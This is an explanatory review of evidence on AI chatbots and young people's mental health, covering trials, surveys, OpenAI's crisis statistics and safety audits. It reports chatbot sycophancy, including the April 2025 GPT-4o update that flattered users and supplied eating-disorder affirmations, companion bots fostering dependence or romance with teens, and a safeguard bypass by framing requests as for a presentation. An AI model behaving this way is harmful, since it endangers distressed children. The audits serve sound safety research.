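In the British trial, participants who had discussed a personal problem were no more likely to say that the chatbot's advice made them feel better than those who had talked about hobbies, and their well-being two to three weeks later was no better. Perhaps any friendly conversation helps a little, but the trial couldn't test this because it had no group that didn't use a chatbot.

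Experts who judge a chatbot's advice are less open to flattery than the person receiving it. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared language models' advice on well-being with the most upvoted advice on Reddit, and ranked the models higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth. This is decent evidence that a typical reply is sensible, but chatbots can still fail the people who most need someone to disagree with them. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models on Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and found that the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

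### The students who credited Replika with saving their lives

The most striking testimony in chatbots' favour is several years old and comes from *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 1,006 adult students who used Replika. Thirty of them (3%) volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. One wrote that at least once Replika had almost certainly been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life".

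The survey also found smaller benefits. About 63% of the students described at least one positive outcome, such as companionship, something like therapy, or a change in their behavior. Outside the group of thirty, 23% said Replika had stimulated their relationships with other people and 8% said it had displaced them, while the rest reported neither. Among the few students with complaints, one felt dependent on Replika and two disliked its sexual conversations.

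Like the families' lawsuits, these accounts are claims about what would have happened without the chatbot. The students knew their own state of mind better than a parent can know a child's, but they could not observe that outcome either. If the lawsuits are evidence that chatbots sometimes contribute to a death, the students' accounts are also evidence that chatbots sometimes help prevent one.

Neither kind of account gives a reliable rate. Maples and colleagues invited people from a list of Replika users and accepted only those who had used it for more than a month, which excluded many who had tried it and disliked it. They also could not hear from users who had died. The researchers warn of selection bias.

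Replika was also a different product in late 2021, when participants gave their answers. It combined generated text with scripts by clinical psychologists, and if a user mentioned suicide, it immediately referred them to a crisis line. The results may not apply well to a 14-year-old who uses a newer companion chatbot.

### Trials of chatbots built for therapy

Trials of purpose-built therapy chatbots provide better evidence. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, *NEJM AI*, March 2025) reports the best-known one. A Dartmouth College team recruited 210 adults who had depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The team randomly assigned 106 to use a chatbot named Therabot and 104 to a waiting list.

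In the Therabot group, depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% over eight weeks, anxiety symptoms by 31%, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%. Participants used Therabot for an average of about six hours.

These percentages measure change from the start of the trial. People often volunteer for treatment when they feel especially bad, and some would have improved anyway, so the comparison with the waiting list matters more. Therabot users did better than people on the waiting list for all three conditions, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Part of that advantage may have come from attention and hope, since people on a waiting list know they are not being treated. Jacobson, the senior author, compares the results to those of ordinary outpatient therapy, but no group in the trial received it.

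The trial is fairly strong evidence that a chatbot can help some adults, but weak evidence about ChatGPT or Character.AI. The Dartmouth team trained Therabot on its own material, developed from established therapeutic practice. If a user mentioned suicide, a button appeared for calling emergency services or a crisis line. Staff also checked conversations and were ready to step in, whereas no research team monitors a teenager's conversations with a general-purpose chatbot. Michael Heinz, the first author, says that no such system is ready to work in mental health without supervision.

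There is much less evidence for young people. In *Generative AI in Youth Mental Health Apps*, Høgsdal, Kyrrestad and Kaiser (2026) searched four databases for studies of such apps among people aged 11 to 24 and found only five.

| App | Participants | Comparison group | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alongside | 116, aged 10–18 | None | No overall change in anxiety or depression; less distress at one month but not at three; less hopelessness at three months |
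| Douyin companion | 657, average age 21 | Waiting list | Small reductions in depression; less anxiety at four weeks but not at two |
| Moa | 75, average age 20 | Same app without the chatbot | Less procrastination; no effect on stress |
| Wayhaven | 50, average age 22 | None | Small reductions in anxiety and depression after one week |
| BrotherlyACT | 15, aged 15–24 | None | Users found it easy to use; no mental health results |

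Only Alongside's participants were mostly under 18, and its study had no comparison group. The Douyin trial, the largest, found an effect that accounted for about 1.6% of the variation in depression scores after two weeks and 0.5% after four. Even a small benefit could be worthwhile if an app is cheap and reaches millions, but this one is far below Therabot's 51%.

None of the five studies systematically looked for harm. Høgsdal and colleagues point out that the lack of reported harm may therefore reflect a lack of investigation.

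### Distress may come before chatbot use

Sceptical researchers mainly argue that distress may lead to heavy chatbot use, as the compensatory use model predicts, rather than heavy use leading to distress. This argument doesn't depend on any of these benefits being real.

In *AI Technology panic*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) found that among 3,843 Chinese adolescents, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. They concluded that "excessive panic" was unnecessary. However, they collected their data in 2022, mostly or entirely before ChatGPT was released.

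A more recent survey, *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, found that adolescents who had suffered emotional abuse tended to be more dependent on AI. A chatbot is unlikely to have caused the abuse, so abuse is plausibly a separate cause of both children's unhappiness and their attraction to a companion that never shouts at them. But the survey measured everything only once and didn't cover why these adolescents used AI.

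The argument is a good reason to distrust simple correlations, but we learn little from it about what happens after a distressed child starts using a chatbot. If sceptics are right about who uses chatbots most, the heaviest users are also the children a bad reply could hurt most. That would make safeguards more important, even though it weakens the surveys as evidence of harm.

### How much it means that nobody has found harm

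The absence of proof is reassuring only to the extent that researchers were likely to find harm if it existed. If a chatbot seriously harms a share r of its users, the chance that a study of n users contains no such case is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a harm that affects one user in 10,000, a study the size of Alongside's, with 116 people, would contain no case about 99% of the time, so finding none would be little evidence that the harm doesn't exist.

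Sceptics have a stronger case on common problems such as low mood. If chatbots made a large proportion of teenagers much sadder, good studies of a few thousand teenagers would probably detect it. But few such studies exist, and many of them are short.

Harm that builds up slowly would be easy to miss. In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) had six chatbot models talk to simulated children and young adults for 30 simulated days, and scored the safety of each day's conversation. By the end, the average score was still as good as the first day's in only 38% to 56% of trials, depending on the model. They conclude that short tests overestimate safety.

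This simulation is weak evidence that risk accumulates over weeks. Even if daily scores only fluctuated around a steady level, the average would fall below the first day's score in about half of the trials. The trials also used simulated children, who can't be harmed. Accumulating risk is still plausible, and it fits the long conversations in the lawsuits.

### Earlier panics over new media

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. Many parents today would be happy for their children to listen to radio plays instead of using their phones.

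The psychologist Amy Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, uses this example to introduce a pattern that she also finds in the alarms over comic books, television, video games and social media. She divides it into four stages:

1. *Panic creation.* A new technology takes up more and more of children's free time. Adults assume that it affects all children in much the same way, and connect it to some trouble that already worries them, such as youth crime.
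2. *Political outsourcing.* Politicians win attention by standing up to the technology, and leave it to scientists to find answers.
3. *Wheel reinvention.* Researchers have little theory to carry over from the last technology, so they start again with the crude question of whether the new one is bad for children.
4. *No progress, new panic.* The evidence comes too slowly to guide policy, and then another technology arrives and takes over everyone's attention.

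Comic books caused similar alarm. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed them for children's maladjustment, and his work helped bring about laws restricting them. Adolescent aggression remained a problem, and people later blamed it on video games and song lyrics.

Some of the debate about chatbots fits the pattern. Attorneys general get headlines for suing an unpopular company, and surveys about "AI" don't distinguish homework help from a simulated girlfriend. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* notes that portable cameras and drones also caused alarm before people got used to them, and suggests that some current concerns about AI may fade in the same way.

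But a concern can fade even if it was right. Orben argues that old worries usually subside because people start worrying about a newer technology, not because research has shown the old one to be safe. Familiarity probably contributes too. *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* reports that people with personal experience of a new technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. That may explain why each generation fears something different, but familiarity with a product doesn't show that it is safe.

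The list of past panics is also selective, since people rarely use the word "panic" for a worry that turned out to be justified. At most, the history is a reason to start with some doubt about claims that a new technology is ruining children. It isn't evidence of whether a particular chatbot discouraged a particular boy from telling his family he was suicidal. Unlike a radio drama, which sent the same words to every listener, a chatbot writes its reply to one child. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, draws the opposite lesson from recent history, saying that social media "should've been a practice run" for dealing with companion chatbots (Australian Psychological Society's *Experts alarmed over chatbot harm to teens*).

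Orben herself writes that a harmful new technology will eventually appear, and that by the time researchers agree about a product, it may be too embedded in daily life to change easily. She considers blanket precaution too extreme because it ignores benefits, but wants governments to act on incomplete evidence, monitor the results and correct their mistakes.

She advises researchers to stop studying a technology as a whole. A useful study would specify one kind of use, which children it concerns, and over what period, then measure how large the effect is and determine whether distress or use comes first. For chatbots, researchers might test whether, and by how much, a month of late-night conversations about self-harm changes how often already depressed 14-year-olds hurt themselves.

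## Why small rates matter when a billion people use a product

Serious harm from chatbots could be as rare as the companies say and still affect a great many people, because so many people use them. Public-health researchers have long reasoned this way about diet, smoking and blood pressure. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made the classic version of the argument in his 1985 paper "Sick Individuals and Sick Populations."

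Rose pointed out that doctors usually ask why one person fell ill and another didn't. Asking why one population has so much more illness than another is a different question, and it can have a different answer. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, he wrote, studies comparing people with and without lung cancer would lead us to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because only inherited susceptibility would differ between the two groups.

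He also showed that most cases of a condition can come from people at low risk. In his figures for Down's syndrome, the risk was 0.7 per 1,000 births for mothers under 30 and 13.1 per 1,000 for mothers aged 40 to 44. But 78% of births were to mothers under 30, so they had about half of all the babies with Down's syndrome, while mothers aged 40 and over had 13%.

Something similar could be true of chatbots. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms 1 in 1,000 of the million users who are already in crisis, and 1 in 100,000 of its 500 million other users. It would harm 1,000 people in crisis and 5,000 others. A company that protected only the users in crisis would prevent a sixth of the harm. These numbers are invented, but they show why it may not be enough to identify vulnerable users and treat them differently.

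A measure can do a population a lot of good while doing very little for each person in it, which Rose called the prevention paradox. Most people who wear a seat belt never need it. If a chatbot safeguard prevented one serious injury per 100,000 children, it could be well worth having, but the families of the other 99,999 might notice only that the chatbot had become slightly more annoying to use.

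A weak statistical relationship can also hide a large effect. Michael Marmot, in *Economic and social determinants of disease* (2001), describes a study of British civil servants in which age, smoking and job level together explained only 7% of the individual variation in deaths from lung cancer, since most smokers die of something else. Yet 95% of the lung cancer deaths were among smokers. So if a survey finds that chatbot use explains 1% of the variation in teenagers' moods, we can't dismiss the link as too small to matter, though we also can't assume that chatbots caused it.

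As chatbots spread, researchers will face the problem Rose described with smoking. About a third of American teens still don't use chatbots, so researchers can compare them with those who do. If nearly everyone used one, the few who didn't would probably be unusual in other ways, and researchers would learn little about chatbots' effects by comparing the two groups.

Rose was mostly writing about risks that other researchers had measured. Nobody has measured the equivalent risk for chatbots, and if that risk is zero, it causes no harm even among a billion users. In *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*, Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa (2026) warn that use on this scale may trigger a public health crisis, but they also argue that well-designed chatbots could close the worldwide gap between people who need mental health care and people who get it. Their evidence for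 a crisis is mostly individual cases and studies of how chatbots reply.

They call for independent trials with enough participants, and for a public register where users, relatives and health professionals could report harm, as they can for medicines. A register would have some of the same weaknesses as the lawsuits, since nobody would know what share of real cases it contained. But if it recorded dates, a sudden jump in reports after a new model was released would be a useful warning.

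### People in crisis among ChatGPT's users

The most widely quoted figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates what share of users show signs of a crisis in a given week. The Daily Aus' *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress each week* converted two of the percentages into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. The table does the same for all three percentages.

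| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

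These are estimates of how many people's conversations contain warning signs. They don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress or replied badly. A man who has had manic episodes for 20 years and mentions one to ChatGPT would count towards the 560,000. Futurism wrongly presented the figures as evidence of crises that follow when a sycophantic chatbot validates someone's delusions. It also reported that 2.4 million people were confiding suicidal thoughts, double the number OpenAI's percentage gives. It may have added in the people with signs of emotional attachment.

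For comparison, if 9.5% of American high-school students attempt suicide in a year, each in only one week, about 0.18% do so in an average week. Adults attempt suicide less often than teenagers, but suicidal thoughts and plans are more common than attempts. A weekly rate of 0.15% is therefore unsurprising, and most or all of the 1.2 million might have been suicidal without ChatGPT.

The three groups overlap, so we can't add them up. The total could be between 1.2 million people, if the largest groups contain everyone in the others, and about 3 million, if nobody is in more than one. We also can't turn a weekly figure into a yearly one. If the same people show signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly number is also 1.2 million, but if they are different people each week, it is about 62 million.

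Detection errors add more uncertainty. OpenAI explains that its system has to allow some false alarms to find a useful share of real cases. When a condition is rare, even a very accurate system can flag more people by mistake than correctly. Suppose that 800,000 of the 800 million users were planning suicide, and that the system caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 640,000 people correctly and about 800,000 by mistake, and miss 160,000. OpenAI doesn't say how accurate its system is or whether it corrected the published estimates for such errors, but it warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

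OpenAI seems not to have published newer rates since 2025. Its *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, from October 2026, reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users. If the old rates still held, 1.8 million people a week would show signs of suicidal planning and 840,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But both the users and the product have changed. Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI’s mental health threat* (2026) excerpts an April 2026 article that still relied on the 2025 rates and noted that most such numbers come from when people mainly typed to chatbots. The article predicts that talking aloud to them will make things worse, which is plausible but unproved.

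OpenAI hasn't published separate rates for teenagers. Pew found that 59% of American teens use ChatGPT, which would be about 12 million people. If 0.15% of them showed signs of suicidal planning each week, the same as the average for all ages, that would be 18,000 teenagers, but the true rate for teens could be much higher or lower. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), the company says that less than 2% of teens use ChatGPT for over three hours straight, which could include up to 240,000 Americans.

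### Why a 9% failure rate doesn't mean 108,000 failures

OpenAI also tested its new model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and found that 91% of the replies met its standards. The 9% failure rate in these difficult conversations may not hold for the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT fails 108,000 of them every week.

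The calculation is wrong because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to draw a bad reply. OpenAI says the error rates from this test don't represent ordinary use, so they can't be used to estimate how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

OpenAI counts any reply that falls short of its desired behaviour as a failure, so a failed test doesn't necessarily mean the reply was dangerous. The reply could be a kind and sensible answer that leaves out one recommended step.

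The calculation also does not distinguish conversations from people. Someone in crisis may receive dozens of replies in a week. If ChatGPT failed on 0.5% of replies to such people, and the failures were independent, someone who received 20 replies would have a 9.5% chance of getting at least one bad one (1 − 0.995²⁰). So the number of people who get a bad reply could be far below 108,000, or above it.

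We can't know how often ChatGPT fails people in crisis unless OpenAI publishes the failure rate in a representative sample of their real conversations. The company says the rate in real use fell by about 65% after its changes, but not what the rate was. A 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%, and at this scale that difference could affect a great many people.

### Three illustrations

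Nobody knows whether chatbots raise or lower the risk of suicide, or by how much. The calculations below use assumed effects to illustrate how much a small change could matter, so their results are not estimates of harm.

About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 90,000 of a billion chatbot users would die by suicide each year, or 1,700 a week, even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised or lowered the rate by 1%, about 900 more or fewer people would die each year, though the average user's risk would change by less than one in a million. Far fewer of the deaths would be among children than adults, because suicide is much rarer at young ages.

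*Detection.* Now suppose that chatbots raised the suicide rate by 10%, from 9 to 9.9 per 100,000. A study comparing users with non-users would need about this many people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₀ + p₁) / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the yearly rates without and with chatbots. The number 1.96 reflects the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The study would need about 18 million people per group, followed for a year. Roughly 1,650 people in one group and 1,810 in the other would die by suicide. To detect a rise of 1%, the study would need about 1.75 billion people per group, so chatbots could cause 900 deaths a year that a study of this design could not detect.

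More common outcomes are much more practical to study. If 9.5% of high-school students attempt suicide in a year, a study with about 16,000 students in each group could detect a 10% rise in attempts. That is a large study, but universities have run larger ones.

*A small shift in everyone.* Suppose everyone had a score for their risk of depression, and the scores followed a normal distribution, or bell curve. About 2.3% of people would be in a high-risk group, meaning that they scored more than two standard deviations above the original average. If chatbots raised everyone's score by a tenth of a standard deviation, the person in the middle would move to the old 54th percentile. Hardly anyone would notice the change in themselves. But the high-risk group would grow from 2.3% to 2.9% of the population, an increase of about a quarter, or six million people in a billion. The share more than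 three standard deviations above the original average would grow by 38%.

This illustration depends on chatbots affecting everyone equally. The high-risk group wouldn't grow at all if they only made cheerful people slightly less cheerful, but it could grow by more if they mainly affected people who were already struggling. A randomised trial with about 1,600 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the shift, so researchers don't need to wait for the companies' data to study effects on common problems such as low mood.

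### When everyone gets advice from the same model

People used to get advice from millions of different friends, relatives, teachers and magazines. Much of it was bad, but the mistakes varied from one source to another. When hundreds of millions of people ask the same model, they can all get the same mistake.

Suppose a million teenagers ask a question that any adviser has a 1% chance of getting dangerously wrong. If each teenager asks a different person, and those people's mistakes are unrelated, about 10,000 teenagers will get a dangerous answer. If they all ask one model that always gives the same answer, there is a 99% chance that nobody gets a dangerous answer and a 1% chance that all million do. The expected number is 10,000 either way, but only the single model has a realistic chance of giving all million a dangerous answer.

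Real chatbots are somewhere in between. Their replies depend on the wording of the question, the conversation so far and chance, and teenagers use models from several companies. But ChatGPT is much more popular with American teens than any rival, so a second opinion may come from the same source and add little. For example, a girl who asks ChatGPT whether it is safe to skip meals before a race might check the answer with a friend who may have asked ChatGPT too.

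Shared mistakes are easier to discover, however. A researcher who finds a dangerous reply in one account has probably found a problem that affects many others, and the company can fix it for all of them. There is no comparable way to find out what advice children get from their relatives.

### The update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to a company post archived by Longterm Wiki. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

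OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes that had each looked like an improvement may have combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the sycophancy worse.

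OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Automated tests generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because users liked the new version. It later called that decision "the wrong call". The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem, since people tend to prefer a flattering chatbot, as Cheng and colleagues found in their experiments.

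The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and was complete the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the whole episode lasted about five days.

Nobody knows whether the update seriously harmed anyone. If it had seriously harmed one user in a million, a rate invented for illustration, there would have been about 500 victims scattered around the world. Their families would have had little reason to suspect a software update, particularly as OpenAI hadn't announced it in advance. The company concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

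A company of this size could also run much better A/B tests. Suppose that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, and that a new version would raise this share by 10%, to 0.165%. OpenAI could detect the rise in one week with about 1.1 million users in each group. Together, the two groups would have made up less than half a percent of ChatGPT's users in April 2025. OpenAI would still have to find out why the share rose, because a more sympathetic chatbot might simply encourage people to mention plans they would otherwise have kept to themselves. And if there were reason to expect harm, the company would need to justify giving the new version to a million people.

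### Benefits and repairs also scale

Small benefits add up in the same way. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that 18 million people a week use ChatGPT's interactive maths and science features. If one in a hundred of them came to understand something that had baffled them in class, that would be 180,000 people, though the number of users alone doesn't show that this happens.

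Digital mental health treatments often fail because people stop using them. Bockting and colleagues note that up to 96% of users can drop out when no human guides them, and they expect chatbots to hold people's attention better. If so, even a modestly effective chatbot could help many people who would quit other apps. But people who keep coming back to a chatbot also have more opportunity to become dependent on it.

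A fix can reach users as quickly as a fault. Retraining thousands of counsellors would take years, but OpenAI replaced its faulty model in about a day. It also automatically applies its protections for teenagers to any account it estimates belongs to someone under 18, so families don't have to turn them on.

Safeguards that rely on human staff are much harder to expand. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages. If staff spent five minutes a week on each of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning, OpenAI would need about 2,500 full-time reviewers for that task alone. A company might reasonably hire them, but most safeguards will probably have to be automatic.

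Automatic safeguards can have side effects, and those also grow with the number of users. Rose described a trial in which clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug, seemed to have killed more people than it saved, even though fatal complications affected only about one patient in 1,000 each year. He argued that removing a harmful exposure that began only recently can be presumed safe to some extent, but that adding a new form of protection requires good evidence that it does no harm. By that standard, a company would need little evidence of safety to make its chatbot less flattering, but much more to make it end the conversation whenever a teenager mentions suicide.

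## How often do chatbots give children harmful replies?

Estimates range from about one in six to more than half, largely because studies measure different things. Surveys measure the share of children who remember a bad experience, while audits measure the share of replies to a chosen set of messages that are bad.

### What children report

In the survey that Florida cites in its lawsuit, the criminologists Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin asked 3,466 American teens about 13 kinds of bad experience with chatbots, and 47.1% reported at least one. According to Florida Atlantic University, where Hinduja works, nearly a third said a chatbot had asked for personal information that made them uncomfortable, 23% felt manipulated or pressured, and 17% said a chatbot had shared false information about them. Nagata and colleagues cite the figures for the most serious items: 14.7% for encouragement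 to self-harm and 13.0% for suicidal thoughts.

The university's announcement describes the 47.1% in one place as a share of chatbot users and in another as a share of all teens surveyed. *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) gives it as a share of users, which is more plausible. Since 60.2% of the teens had used a chatbot, about 28% of all teens would then have had at least one of these experiences. If the 47.1% were a share of all teens, 78% of users would have had one.

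The announcement doesn't give the wording of the questions, which could matter a lot. For example, a chatbot asks for personal information if it asks for a girl's address, but also if it asks which year she is in at school.

Some teens also seem to have said yes too readily. Nearly half of the users said they had turned to chatbots for emotional or mental health support, which is about 30% of all teens, compared with 12% in the Pew survey. In any survey of teenagers, a few tick boxes as a joke or without reading. If 5% of users had said yes to everything, a true rate of about 10% for encouragement to self-harm would appear as 14.7%, and a true rate of 1% would appear as 6%.

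Nobody has shown that this happened, but the harms seem to cluster in the same people. The rates for just six of the 13 items (the five above and the 18.7% who reported encouragement to do something unethical or illegal) add up to 119%, so teens who reported any harm must have reported at least 2.5 harms on average. Careless answers could produce that pattern, and so could a minority of teens who use riskier products or use them more heavily.

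Thirteen-year-olds reported harmful replies more often than older teens in several categories, including encouragement to self-harm, although they were no more likely to have used a chatbot. This may be because they use chatbots differently. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) analysed what 3,363 young people typed into AI apps on devices with parental-monitoring software. Older adolescents more often used the apps as tools, while violence and romantic or sexual role-play were relatively more common among younger users. Younger teens may also find the same reply more upsetting, or be more likely to give joke answers to survey questions.

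The comparable figure in the Common Sense Media census is much lower. About 17% of young chatbot users had seen something they felt wasn't okay for their age. Only 33% of these children had told a trusted adult, according to Techno Sapiens' *New data*. The 33% figure comes from roughly 137 children, so it could easily be off by eight points.

One advantage of the census is that interviewers first tested its questions on young people, as SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026) explains. But people usually report less when asked one general question than when given a list of 13 specific ones, because a list jogs their memories. A boy who felt pressured to reveal a secret might not think of that as material unsuited to his age.

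Both surveys can also miss harmful replies that children welcome. A girl who asks for a starvation diet and gets one may feel that the chatbot helped her. Surveys that rely on self-reports could therefore count far too few replies of that kind.

### Audits from 2025

In August 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published an early and widely reported audit of ChatGPT. According to CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, researchers set up three accounts as American 13-year-olds: one depressed and suicidal, one fixated on losing weight, and one curious about alcohol and drugs. They prepared 20 prompts for each account and collected 20 replies to each prompt. They judged 638 of the 1,200 replies (53%) harmful, as Vilcarino reported in *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (2025).

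ChatGPT recommended crisis lines, but the researchers found they could get round its safeguards by saying the information was for a presentation. CCDH's chief executive said they hadn't been trying to trick it. O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) reviewed more than three hours of the conversations for the Associated Press in *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. OpenAI replied that it trains ChatGPT to direct people who express harmful thoughts to professionals or loved ones, and that it was working to detect distress better.

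The percentage depends on the choice of prompts, as it does in OpenAI's own test of difficult conversations. This test used 60 prompts about severe dangers. The result is good evidence that a child could get dangerous replies from ChatGPT without much effort in the summer of 2025, but OpenAI has replaced its models several times since.

*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) compared types of chatbot. One researcher posed as an adolescent and had a separate conversation with each of 25 popular chatbots about each of three crises (suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use). Two paediatricians then graded the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

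| Paediatricians' verdict | General-purpose (30 conversations) | Companion (45 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 83.3% | 22.2% |
| Empathetic | 93.3% | 42.2% |
| Recognised the need for more help | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Referred the teen to a specific resource | 73.3% | 11.1% |

The numbers of conversations are small, but the gaps are too large for chance to explain. The companion chatbots did worse even on empathy. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) describes the remaining 78% of companion replies as failures to respond appropriately. That is a little harsh, because "appropriate" here means the top mark on a three-point scale, and some of those replies may have earned the middle mark.

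Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, posed as three troubled teenagers and put six bad ideas to each of ten chatbots to see whether they would agree. Nine backed a depressed 15-year-old's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month and talk only to her AI friends. Three supported her wish to join those friends "in eternity", apparently without recognising a euphemism for suicide. But all ten opposed a boy's plan to try cocaine, and nine opposed taking a knife to school.

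The 90% figure for backing the girl's withdrawal comes from ten bots, only two of which were companions, so it is not a rate for companion chatbots. The other eight were general-purpose chatbots, therapy apps and role-play characters. Across all six proposals, Clark counted 19 endorsements out of 60, or about a third (his tables add up to 20). The two companions did worst, backing more than half of what he proposed. Clark chose the bots, played the teenagers and scored the answers himself. He also praised the bots for being supportive and pressed them to take a side, which may have made them more agreeable, though real teenagers do both of these things too.

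### Audits of newer models

According to the review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, chatbots had become much better by August 2026 at responding to explicit statements such as "I want to end it". The largest audit of current models suggests that they still respond poorly to hints.

That audit, *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covered 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbot configurations. Twelve clinicians helped write its 106 scenarios about teens aged 13 to 17, which involved crises, health advice and attachment to the chatbot. One language model played the teen for up to 20 exchanges, and another graded the chatbot's replies against 22 criteria. The team ran every scenario both with and without standing instructions that included the user's age and directions to put safety first, avoid romance and encourage support from other people.

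| Criterion | Failure rate without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Encouraging emotional dependence, or not helping to reduce it | 54% | 15% |
| Romantic or sexual relationship with the teen | 26% | 5% |
| Help with dangerous substance use | 56% | 22% |
| Missing indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Poor response to self-harm | about 75% | about 75% |

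The instruction worked well against behaviour it explicitly discouraged, but it barely helped chatbots notice hints. Even the improvement on emotional dependence is smaller than it looks, because many failures became only partial passes.

Each scenario had about nine versions, in which the teen revealed more or less, accepted or declined help, or pushed back. Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version, so the rates above are not the chance that a single conversation goes wrong. When they compared teens who accepted help with teens who declined it, the failure rates without the instruction were only 19.9% and 23.7%, which is probably closer to what a single teen would meet in these scenarios.

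Many of the failures are omissions. A chatbot can fail the self-harm criterion if it responds kindly but doesn't ask about injuries or suicidal intent. This omission could matter a great deal to a teenager, but it isn't the same as telling her how to hurt herself.

Failure rates also varied widely between products. Without the instruction, they ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. With the instruction, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 on a high-effort setting had the lowest rate, at 7.5%.

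Chatbots failed more often when teens persisted. For example, when a teen pushed back after a chatbot declined to diagnose a mental illness, failures on that criterion rose by 11.8 percentage points without the instruction and 9.9 with it. Some models save the reasoning they write before replying, which gives a clue to why replies fail. When the reasoning didn't identify a risk, 66% of replies failed. When it identified the risk but didn't include a plan for every step the criterion required, 58% failed, compared with 14% when the plan covered every step. When models deliberately skipped a step, it was usually because the teen had already refused help. A human listener might back off for the same reason, though a trained one would probably try again later.

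The audit has two main weaknesses. The team tested the models through the interfaces that software developers use, so the results leave out any extra protections in the companies' own apps. The grading is also uncertain. On replies that both the grading model and most clinicians had scored, agreement between the model and the clinicians was 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Across all the ratings, the clinicians agreed with one another less than that.

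Telling a model the user's age seems to help even more when the user is a younger child. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) put 500 questions to 13 models, on subjects such as bullying, health and online safety. With no sign that a child was asking, the models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31 out of 5. When they were told that the user was aged 7 to 11, every model scored above 3.8, and the best reached 4.98. The low scores are partly unfair, since a model can't adapt its answer to a child without some sign of the user's age, but real children don't always give one. Replies in Urdu scored lower than replies in English.

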